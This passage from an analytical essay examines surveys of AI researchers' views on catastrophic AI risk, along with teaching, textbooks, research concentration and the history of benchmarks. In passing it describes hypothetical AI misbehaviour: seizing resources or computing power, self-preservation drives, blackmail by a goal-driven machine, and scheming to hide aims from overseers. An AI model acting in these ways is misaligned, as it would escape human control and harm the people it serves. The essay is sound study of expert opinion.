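On the long-run question, 58 percent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 42 percent gave it less. At most 36 percent can have ruled it out entirely, because 64 percent gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. The view that the risk is negligible, which LeCun and Ng hold, therefore belonged to a minority of respondents, though possibly a large one.

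Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something like human extinction. They made up about a third of all respondents, and someone who heard only their overall outlook would probably have thought they were unworried.

The median was also 5 percent in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022. But the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent to the worst outcome fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, although they now expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, with even odds by 2047 instead of 2060. A nearer date would not necessarily raise these estimates, even if distance reassures people, because respondents had to assume that such machines will exist. A person who thinks the danger is real but centuries away could therefore give the same answer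 as a person who expects it next year.

Other teams have found lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 of 2,652 researchers from two of the same conferences took part and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. They also cite a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, in which 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, and they did so before the release of ChatGPT. Still, this result best supports the premise that skepticism is common. A yes-or-no question makes doubters choose a side, whereas someone asked for a percentage can doubt the danger and still answer 5 percent.

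### Whether the question inflates the answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. He argued that this framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity.

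Part of this complaint is about publicity, and a survey that measures opinion correctly can still produce misleading headlines. The more serious worry is that the question itself pushes the answers up. Wording did change the answers in the same survey when the subject was dates. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but those asked about every occupation gave 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents who named the year by which the odds would be even put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that, because of such differences, even the group's combined answer to any one question is an unreliable guide.

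Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Karger and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Grace and colleagues discuss, asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. If machine learning researchers reacted as strongly, an answer of 5 percent could become about one in 20 million, which is close to Ng's figure.

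AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace answers critics of the survey, gives several reasons to doubt that respondents wrote figures like 5 percent when they meant much smaller ones. A researcher whose real guess is one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, though they had had the most opportunity to compare AI with other unlikely events.

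The last reason is weaker than it looks, because thinking about a subject and worrying about it each lead to the other. The other two are good answers to the charge of careless typing, but they do less against the possibility that people have no number in mind until someone asks, and then pick one that seems reasonable for the kind of box in front of them. The lightning example isn't neutral either, since it invites people to think of AI as another freak accident. To find out, someone would have to ask machine learning researchers in both formats. The 5 percent figure is decent evidence that most researchers don't treat the risk as negligible when asked for a percentage, but poor evidence that they believe it is 5 percent rather than 1.

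### Who did not answer

Five of every six researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond, and their opinions could differ from those of the people who did. The median is fairly sensitive to such a difference. Among respondents, 58 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If 49 percent of nonrespondents would have done the same, the share for the whole group would be about half, and any larger gap would put the median below 5 percent. But even with a much larger gap, many researchers would still take the danger seriously. If nonrespondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5 percent or more, a third of the whole group would still do so.

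AI Impacts tried to keep the gap small. It offered each person $50 or a donation to charity, and its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Some people still looked at the questions and left, as Dietterich did. The survey software recorded 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them had put the worst outcome below 5 percent, the share giving 5 percent or more would have fallen from 58 percent to just under half, so protest on this scale could move the median only slightly.

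The survey did not get its result by attracting worried people. The best evidence is that AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who had little reason to seek out the survey. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent. Only about 10 percent of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which limits how many safety specialists could have taken part. But half of the people who had hardly considered the question gave an answer of 5 percent or more, and such answers can't reflect much independent thought. The discount for shared opinions therefore applies to worried respondents as well as unworried ones.

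Other differences in who responded bias the results in opposite directions. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of disaster.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. AlexChalk asked for newer figures in a July 2025 forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. The 2023 figures are still the ones to use. The *FAQ* includes one small finding from the 2024 round, in which AI Impacts let people say why they were declining. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of invitees did so. Two of them declined because they expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to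 long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Objecting to that shift of attention fits the fourth kind of skepticism, the view that catastrophe is less urgent than other harms. If people who hold this view tend to decline surveys about extinction, those surveys will undercount them.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They work in a University College London department that studies science and technology as social activities, and they think forecasts hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special access to the future and left no room for other ways of describing what might go wrong. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team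 explains that it valued the answers for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for their predictive power.

O’Donovan and colleagues collected the names of people who had posted papers on AI to a large public archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them at random. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts every survey started, but they analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the people they invited. They did not pay participants, and they concede that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Their sample is larger and more mixed than AI Impacts', since it includes social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it as a tool.

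One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. Alignment and control, which covers worries that AI will not follow human values or stay under human direction, accounted for 4.0 percent.

With so many categories, every share is small. The largest, malicious use, reached only 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and lost jobs at 7.1. Existential risk came sixteenth. The categories also split up related worries. Apart from existential risk and alignment, there were separate categories for advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together the five come to at most 12 percent, and less if some answers fell into two of them. O’Donovan and colleagues combine malicious use, misuse,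 overuse and uncritical use, and find that nearly a quarter of the answers mention at least one. When related categories are combined on both sides, worries about how people use AI outnumber worries about AI itself getting out of control by about two to one, a much smaller ratio than the 3 percent figure suggests.

Some of the answers are plainly skeptical. One respondent in the malicious-use category worried about what people do with much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue. Hype was the top worry of 5.1 percent of researchers, more than the share who worried most about extinction. These worries varied with what people expected of the technology. Of the whole sample, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent worried most about existential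 risk or alignment and 2 percent about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent.

The people who expect the most from AI are the most likely to fear it, but only about one in 20 of them rank that fear first among their concerns. The team headlined its public summary with the claim that its survey suggests researchers are not concerned about existential threat. That claim goes too far, because people can be concerned about a threat without ranking it first.

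### Doubts about the current method

In a 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 of its members whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. Scaling up means building larger systems of the same kind with more data and computing power. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent called success "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

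Expert doubt about scaling often reassures outsiders, and it does bear on the view that the danger is too distant to matter, since dangerous systems may be a long way off if the current method leads nowhere. But the question was about one method, and a researcher can expect scaling to fail and also expect a new idea to succeed in five years. Some catastrophes also don't require general intelligence. In the AI Impacts survey, 73 percent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a system far short of human ability in most areas might be able to provide that help.

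The association's members also showed concern about risk. When they had to choose, 77 percent gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly.

The forecast may also be out of date. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), a paper by an academic AI researcher, describes university colleagues as still somewhat cautious about speculation, but reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not manage soon. This is one person's impression, and it does not show whether the progress came from scaling alone or from new methods. It does suggest that doubts about AI capabilities recorded in early 2025 are a poor guide to what the same people believe at the end of 2026.

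### How one person could give all three answers

A researcher could answer "5 percent" to AI Impacts, "misinformation" to the London team and "unlikely" to the association without contradicting herself. She might think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster, perhaps late this century, that fake videos are distorting elections now, and that today's chatbots will need some new ingredient before they can match people at everything.

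If the AI Impacts and London samples describe roughly the same profession, many researchers must see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster and yet worry most about something else. Thirty-eight percent of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, while at most 12 percent of the London respondents named any worry related to existential risk. Even if all of those 12 percent are among the 38, that leaves 26 percent, or about one researcher in four, who fit this description.

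A skeptic could reply that this shows the probabilities are not sincere, since anyone who truly believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction would surely put it at the top of the list. The objection has some force, and it fits the suspicion that people pick a respectable-looking number on the spot. But people don't always worry in proportion to the stakes. Most of us are certain that we will die, yet spend more time worrying about money. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* similarly observes that some AI researchers say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough but otherwise seem to live as before.

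AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its survey respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme", followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. More than 30 percent chose one of those answers for each of the other scenarios, including a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. AI Impacts' respondents, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5 percent, put misinformation first, much as the London respondents ranked it near the top. The two teams got similar results even though they disagree about which question is worth asking.

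O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, about 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. These respondents are hard to classify as either dismissive or alarmed, but reporting the profession's "skepticism" as a single number requires counting them as one or the other.

### Opinion about slowing down

Since then, surveys and statements have turned to policy. Sandle (2026) reported in early November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favor slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most capable models. If that held for the whole field, it would be a marked change. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current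 one and 39 percent a faster one. In the London survey a year later, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent were in favor, according to early results reported by Tech Brew (2025).

The November figure doesn't prove a trend in this series, because without its sample, response rate and exact wording, nobody can tell whether researchers changed their minds or a different group answered a different question. Slowing and stopping are also very different policies, and a combined share could consist almost entirely of people who want a slightly slower pace. "Frontier development" is narrower than the "global AI progress" in AI Impacts' question, and some university researchers might welcome a slowdown at a few large companies for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July chose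 to sign, so their number does not measure how common their view is.

Policy surveys are indirect evidence about skepticism, because researchers can want to slow AI development without expecting a disaster. A person might favor a pause at a 1 percent risk of extinction because the expected number of deaths is still very large. Another might put the risk at 20 percent and oppose a pause because he expects a less careful country to take the lead. A policy survey can show that fewer researchers are relaxed about AI, but not how probable they think a catastrophe is.

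### How far the premise holds

Most researchers did not dismiss the risk in 2023, if dismissing it means considering its probability negligible. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought the probability was more than negligible, and nonrespondents would have to hold substantially different views to reverse that result by much. The 2022 survey of computational linguists suggests the opposite, but it is smaller, older and confined to one branch of the field. Nothing published since suggests that researchers have become more dismissive.

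Skepticism about timing is more common, though researchers express it as a view about priorities. AI Impacts summarized for respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This is a milder form of the skepticism in Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Still, 70 percent thought that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does.

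In an AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of 671 respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks come almost entirely (11 percent) or to a large extent (44 percent) from misunderstanding AI research. Only 17 percent said not much or hardly at all. This is the survey's clearest sign of a shared professional attitude that the warnings are overstated. But the question didn't say whose concerns it meant, so researchers who give extinction a 5 percent chance could still hold this view if they were thinking of a public that pictures robots from films.

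The view that other harms matter more has the widest support in both the London survey and the AI Impacts survey, but it is the least useful as evidence about catastrophe. A researcher who ranks misinformation first is judging what deserves attention, and she might give the same answer whether she thought the chance of extinction was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. A reader who takes her answer as doubt about the risk has misread it, and discounting it for shared culture doesn't correct that mistake.

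Only the low probabilities bear on the question. In 2023, about two in five respondents gave them, a large group but not the near-consensus that outsiders sometimes imagine. An outsider who adopted the profession's median estimate would put the risk at 5 percent, which is not reassuring for a danger of this size.

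## Shared training and unfamiliar arguments

Members of a profession can all make the same mistake about a subject their teachers left out, like Barnett's two students who share a teacher. A researcher who has never encountered an argument cannot evaluate it, and consulting a thousand colleagues with the same gap in their training does not test it any further. Averaging their estimates cannot make up for the gap, because they all share it.

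Researchers' unfamiliarity with the arguments for catastrophic AI risk matters only if those arguments are good. Few researchers have studied astrology, for example, and this doesn't make their forecasts worse. Unfamiliarity doesn't necessarily lead to doubt either, since people who haven't encountered the case for alarm have seldom encountered the best replies to it. Shared training can explain the skepticism only if courses and textbooks omit the arguments and researchers doubt the danger as a result. General courses mostly omit them, though the leading textbook includes them, and there is little evidence that the omission causes doubt.

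### What courses cover

Computer science degrees resemble each other partly by design. Roughly every decade, two professional organizations, ACM and IEEE, issue recommendations for undergraduate teaching. Universities and colleges around the world use them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. In a draft of the AI part of the latest edition, ACM (2023) warns that the technology can have significant effects on society. Its examples are all existing uses of AI: stock trading, news feeds, the screening of job applicants, medical diagnosis and prison sentences.

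*CS229*, Stanford University's general course on machine learning, is an example of the technical teaching. The topics that Stanford (2020) listed for fall 2020 ranged from linear regression through neural networks to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and none concerned safety or social effects. By fall 2025, the last two of the 20 lectures in *CS229* (2025) covered fairness, bias, explainability and privacy. The topic list for one lecture on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, ended with "safety".

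The course schedules are consistent with people entering machine learning without ever being required to study catastrophic risk. However, lecturers may cover much that the schedules don't list, and a course on statistical methods has no more duty to discuss extinction than a course on organic chemistry has to discuss nerve gas.

Courses about AI and society would be the natural place to discuss catastrophic risk. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six of them closely. All six covered harms such as bias, loss of privacy, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, and the paper's examples do not include catastrophic risk. Six courses are too few to represent universities worldwide, and the team picked courses partly because they dealt with subjects like bias and privacy. Still, these harms resemble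 the ones researchers named in 2024 when the London team asked what worried them most. Teaching may have influenced those answers, although newspapers cover the same harms and anyone can observe some of them directly.

Textbooks on newer methods have a similar emphasis. *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023), a chapter of Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning*, opens with value alignment, the problem of giving machines goals that match people's. But the harms in its summary are bias, decisions nobody can explain, privacy violations, militarization, fraud and environmental damage.

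### The textbook that raised the question

Researchers have had a chance to learn about the danger from the field's best-known textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, which has raised the subject since its first edition in 1995. That edition's last section was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" and, as Russell recalls in *Human Compatible*, it pointed to good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reported that the third edition, of 2010, had a three-and-a-half-page section on whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race, and that 1,200 universities used the book.

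In those pages Russell and Norvig describe three ways an AI system could become dangerous. It could misjudge a situation, as when a missile defense system wrongly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. Its designers could give it the wrong goal, since a machine told to minimize human suffering might decide to end the human race. Or its own learning could turn it into something nobody intended, which they consider the most serious danger. They also repeat a suggestion by AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

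Minsky's example illustrates what safety specialists call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as computing power or their own survival. A student who read as far as chapter 26 came across the idea, though not under that name.

Russell writes that by 2010 the people who had begun to worry about superhuman AI were mostly outside mainstream research. The dominant textbook had by then included the question for 15 years. Either students seldom read those pages, or they read them and were not persuaded. In the second case, something other than a gap in their reading must explain their doubt.

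The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises the problem in its first chapter. It describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a complete objective and the machine pursues it. Russell and Norvig think this is probably the wrong model in the long run, because nobody can specify everything that people want. A chess machine able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power to win. But almost all the technical material in the book follows the standard model because almost all AI research has, which they call unfortunate. One exception is a result in chapter 16, that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain what they want. Students therefore read a warning in the introduction but practice mostly on problems with objectives already specified, and the practice probably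 shapes their judgment more.

Dedicated teaching on catastrophic risk is recent. *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society* (Hendrycks, 2025) is a textbook on the subject. In fall 2025, Harvard offered a course that *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* describes as the university's first on AI safety, and 65 students enrolled, according to its course evaluation (Harvard, 2025). The schedule of Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) included a session on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and one on scheming, in which a system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The readings covered more than one side and included an essay titled "The Case Against the Singularity". The textbook and the course came too late to affect what researchers told AI Impacts in 2023 or the London team in 2024.

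### What researchers know and believe

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked AI experts which ideas they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's professional contacts, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, a fellowship program in Cambridge, England. About 10 percent (111 people) responded. Two-thirds of them were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

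Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Safety idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
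| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals seek the same means | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

In this survey, 21 percent of AI experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence fairly well or well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37 percent had therefore heard of it, and probably a good many more. People often misquote the survey as showing that only 21 percent had, a mistake that appears in the paper's own abstract.

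Many respondents were also unfamiliar with technical terms from machine learning itself. Forty-three percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training examples. Forty-one percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a way of representing which quantities depend directly on each other. Field took both terms from Stanford's machine learning courses. If specialists don't know all the terms of their own subject, not knowing terms from a neighboring one is less damning than it looks.

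Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The table shows six of them, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
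| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

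On average, academics and people in industry leaned slightly toward the skeptical view that the risks are overstated, while safety researchers firmly rejected it. But the groups were small. The occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, and eight of the 86 were safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they seem to come from seven people, and the industry averages fit 14.

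The three groups nearly agreed about self-preservation. Half of all respondents expected such drives to emerge, although 63 percent had at most heard of the term for the idea. Many of them had evidently reached the idea without the vocabulary, whether from a textbook, a film or their own reflection. A familiarity score measures how much someone has read in one literature, so it is an imperfect guide to whether they have considered the problem.

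Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the cluster named "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that a misbehaving system can always be turned off. In "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected future AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to say that researchers should be concerned. People who leaned toward the tool view tended to know less about safety ideas and to want artificial general intelligence sooner. Those who leaned toward the agent view were less likely to work in engineering.

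These clusters group answers and don't divide the respondents into two camps. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a threshold low enough that many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster. Shared training could produce this pattern, but so could people reasoning consistently from one belief to another. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has good reason to think the risk is overstated, whatever her training.

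### Whether unfamiliarity causes the doubt

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in the answers. With 111 respondents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.40.

That 5 percent could understate the effect of shared ignorance. If no researcher had heard of an argument, familiarity with it would explain none of the differences in their views, even if their ignorance had caused all their doubt. But familiarity did vary in this sample, so the comparison is a reasonable though noisy test.

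The safety researchers alone may account for most of the correlation. If they all rated their knowledge of the term near the top of the scale, and knowledge and doubt were unrelated among everyone else, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.2. This is because the safety researchers rated "overstated" so much lower than the others did. Recomputing the correlation without them would show how much of it they account for.

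Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But skepticism could easily cause the unfamiliarity instead, because people who find the subject silly have no reason to read about it, unlike those who already worry about AI. Harvard's course selected for students who were already interested, since applicants needed a grounding in machine learning and, as the instructor Boaz Barak explained in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), had to submit a homework assignment to apply. Most of Field's safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship, which also paid for the survey and whose applicants presumably already took the danger seriously.

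Differences in temperament could also explain both who reads the safety literature and who worries about catastrophic risk. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, with a philosophical one, which is open to thought experiments about very advanced systems. Someone who likes thought experiments would be drawn to the safety literature and would also find it more convincing.

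Field's survey included a small experiment that avoids these problems by assigning readings at random. Each respondent spent less than five minutes reading one of four short passages, then rated the statements again. One passage was Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem. Another was a vivid forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but by too little to rule out chance.

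Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches less than a course would. But if the doubters lacked only the argument, a clear statement of it by a leading figure in their field should have noticeably shifted the views of at least some of them. Several respondents explained their objections. One complained of naive extrapolation from a set of data points, and another saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These people had read an argument and rejected it because it fell short of their standard of evidence. If their colleagues apply the same standard, that standard is a common cause of their doubts, and more reading would not remove it.

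The AI Impacts survey, which had many more respondents, also fits poorly with the ignorance explanation. Respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave similar estimates to those who had thought less. Thinking about a subject is not the same as reading its literature, but if unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main source of doubt, the estimates should differ more. Unfamiliarity probably explains a modest part of the skepticism, and accounts more for the view that the warnings are overstated than for the low probability estimates.

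### Whether the field's attention has narrowed

People also learn from what their colleagues work on, and there is much more data on this. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. It identified the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across them each year. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets all the attention. It stayed flat until 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years.

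Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found a similar trend by another method. They compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers in a collection of 2.5 million from five disciplines, published between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, while physics and mathematics papers did not. The trend began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. The team attributes the growing similarity to the discipline's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI.

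Both results describe computer science as a whole. AI's share of the discipline's papers rose from 40 to more than 55 percent between 2017 and 2025, according to Lu and colleagues, and that growth could make computer science more uniform even if AI researchers became no more alike. Lu and colleagues also found that 54 percent of moves between subfields were into AI. That figure is weak evidence of a rush into AI, because they sorted researchers into only three subfields (AI, systems and theory), so AI could receive up to half of all moves even if as many people left it as joined it. AI still had a net inflow every year, and the people most likely to switch were in mid-career and moderately well established. Because they had built their reputations in another part of computer science, a common AI curriculum is a weaker explanation for their views. They may have picked up their new colleagues'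 views on risk along with the methods, as Krueger did when he was a newcomer.

Neither team asked anyone about catastrophe. The narrowing makes researchers' agreement weaker evidence, because people who study the same systems can be misled in the same way. Lu and colleagues write that ten thousand researchers who converge on one paradigm "do not probe the frontier in ten thousand directions". But the narrowing came too late to have created the skepticism. Krueger traces the dismissive attitude to 2012 or earlier, and the median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys was the same in 2016, before the jump in concentration, as in 2023.

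The convergence may even have made the arguments for concern better known, because many safety specialists now study language models. Nearly half of Field's respondents knew the alignment problem fairly well or well, and safety appeared only once in Stanford's 2025 schedule, in a lecture on language models.

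## Benchmarks and what counts as evidence

Some of Field's respondents read a clear case for concern and objected that it contained no evidence. In machine learning, evidence usually means a score on a shared test, and researchers have judged each other's work by such scores since the late 1980s. The practice began in speech recognition, which had lost its funders' trust.

### How speech research learned to keep score

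John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, twice persuaded American funders to stop supporting research on language. In 1966 he chaired a committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation. Three years later, in a letter to an acoustics journal, he attacked speech recognition research. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned from the failures, and he called such work "an experience, not an experiment". In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, Liberman judges that the letter did even more damage than the report. Most American researchers left speech recognition or kept to small problems, such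 as recognizing single words from one speaker.

Frederick Jelinek, the subject of the obituary, found an answer to Pierce. After he joined IBM in 1972, his group compared algorithms on a fixed set of recordings, using a scoring formula they had chosen beforehand. A more inspiring theory of language did not help unless the algorithm got more words right. Liberman calls this method "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof".

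The method spread through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder of early AI. According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers, the agency had until then spent decades giving a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its program managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and by one account they judged it partly by the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Researchers were not much more rigorous in judging each other's work. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a senior language researcher recalls that the performance metric used to be "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

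In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager, proposed a competition in which teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Researchers now call this arrangement the common task framework, in which teams compete on a shared data set and are scored by the same measure on hidden test data.

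Wayne's first contest had two entries. A team at Carnegie Mellon University brought a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies brought a statistical model that learned from recordings. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Many AI researchers shared this attitude, and Liberman remembers a graduate student in the 1970s quoting one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." The statistical model won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model beat the hand-written rules decisively. Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but it had settled a dispute they had argued over for years.

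### One turn of the cycle

A benchmark starts when somebody narrows a large ambition, such as giving machines sight, to a task with right answers. In the MNIST benchmark, the task is to look at a small gray image of a handwritten digit and name the digit. The organizers collect labeled images and divide them into two sets. Competitors train their models on the first set, and the second set supplies the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, define the score as an average error:

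R̂(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Here f is the model, n is the number of test images, x₁ is the first image and y₁ is its correct label. The function ℓ compares the model's answer with the label. For MNIST, ℓ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the score is the share of test images the model gets wrong.

Researchers care about this number because it estimates the expected error, the share that the model would get wrong if it saw an endless supply of similar images. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which the estimate is sound. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model must not be trained on them. They must also be independent random draws from the population the researchers want to know about, and there must be enough of them.

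The scores then go on a leaderboard, which ranks the models. A researcher whose model ranks first publishes a table of results with the top score in bold. According to Koch and Peterson, a top score eventually replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for acceptance at the major conferences, though it was not always enough. Other researchers then try to improve slightly on the winning method. When scores have almost no room left to rise, researchers call the task solved and choose a harder one, as happened with MNIST, where current methods get about 99.87 percent of the digits right.

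### How the habit could produce doubt

A researcher who has been through this cycle many times could come to doubt catastrophic risk without examining the arguments for it. He first sees which papers reviewers accept, and learns from this that a claim about an AI system needs a score.

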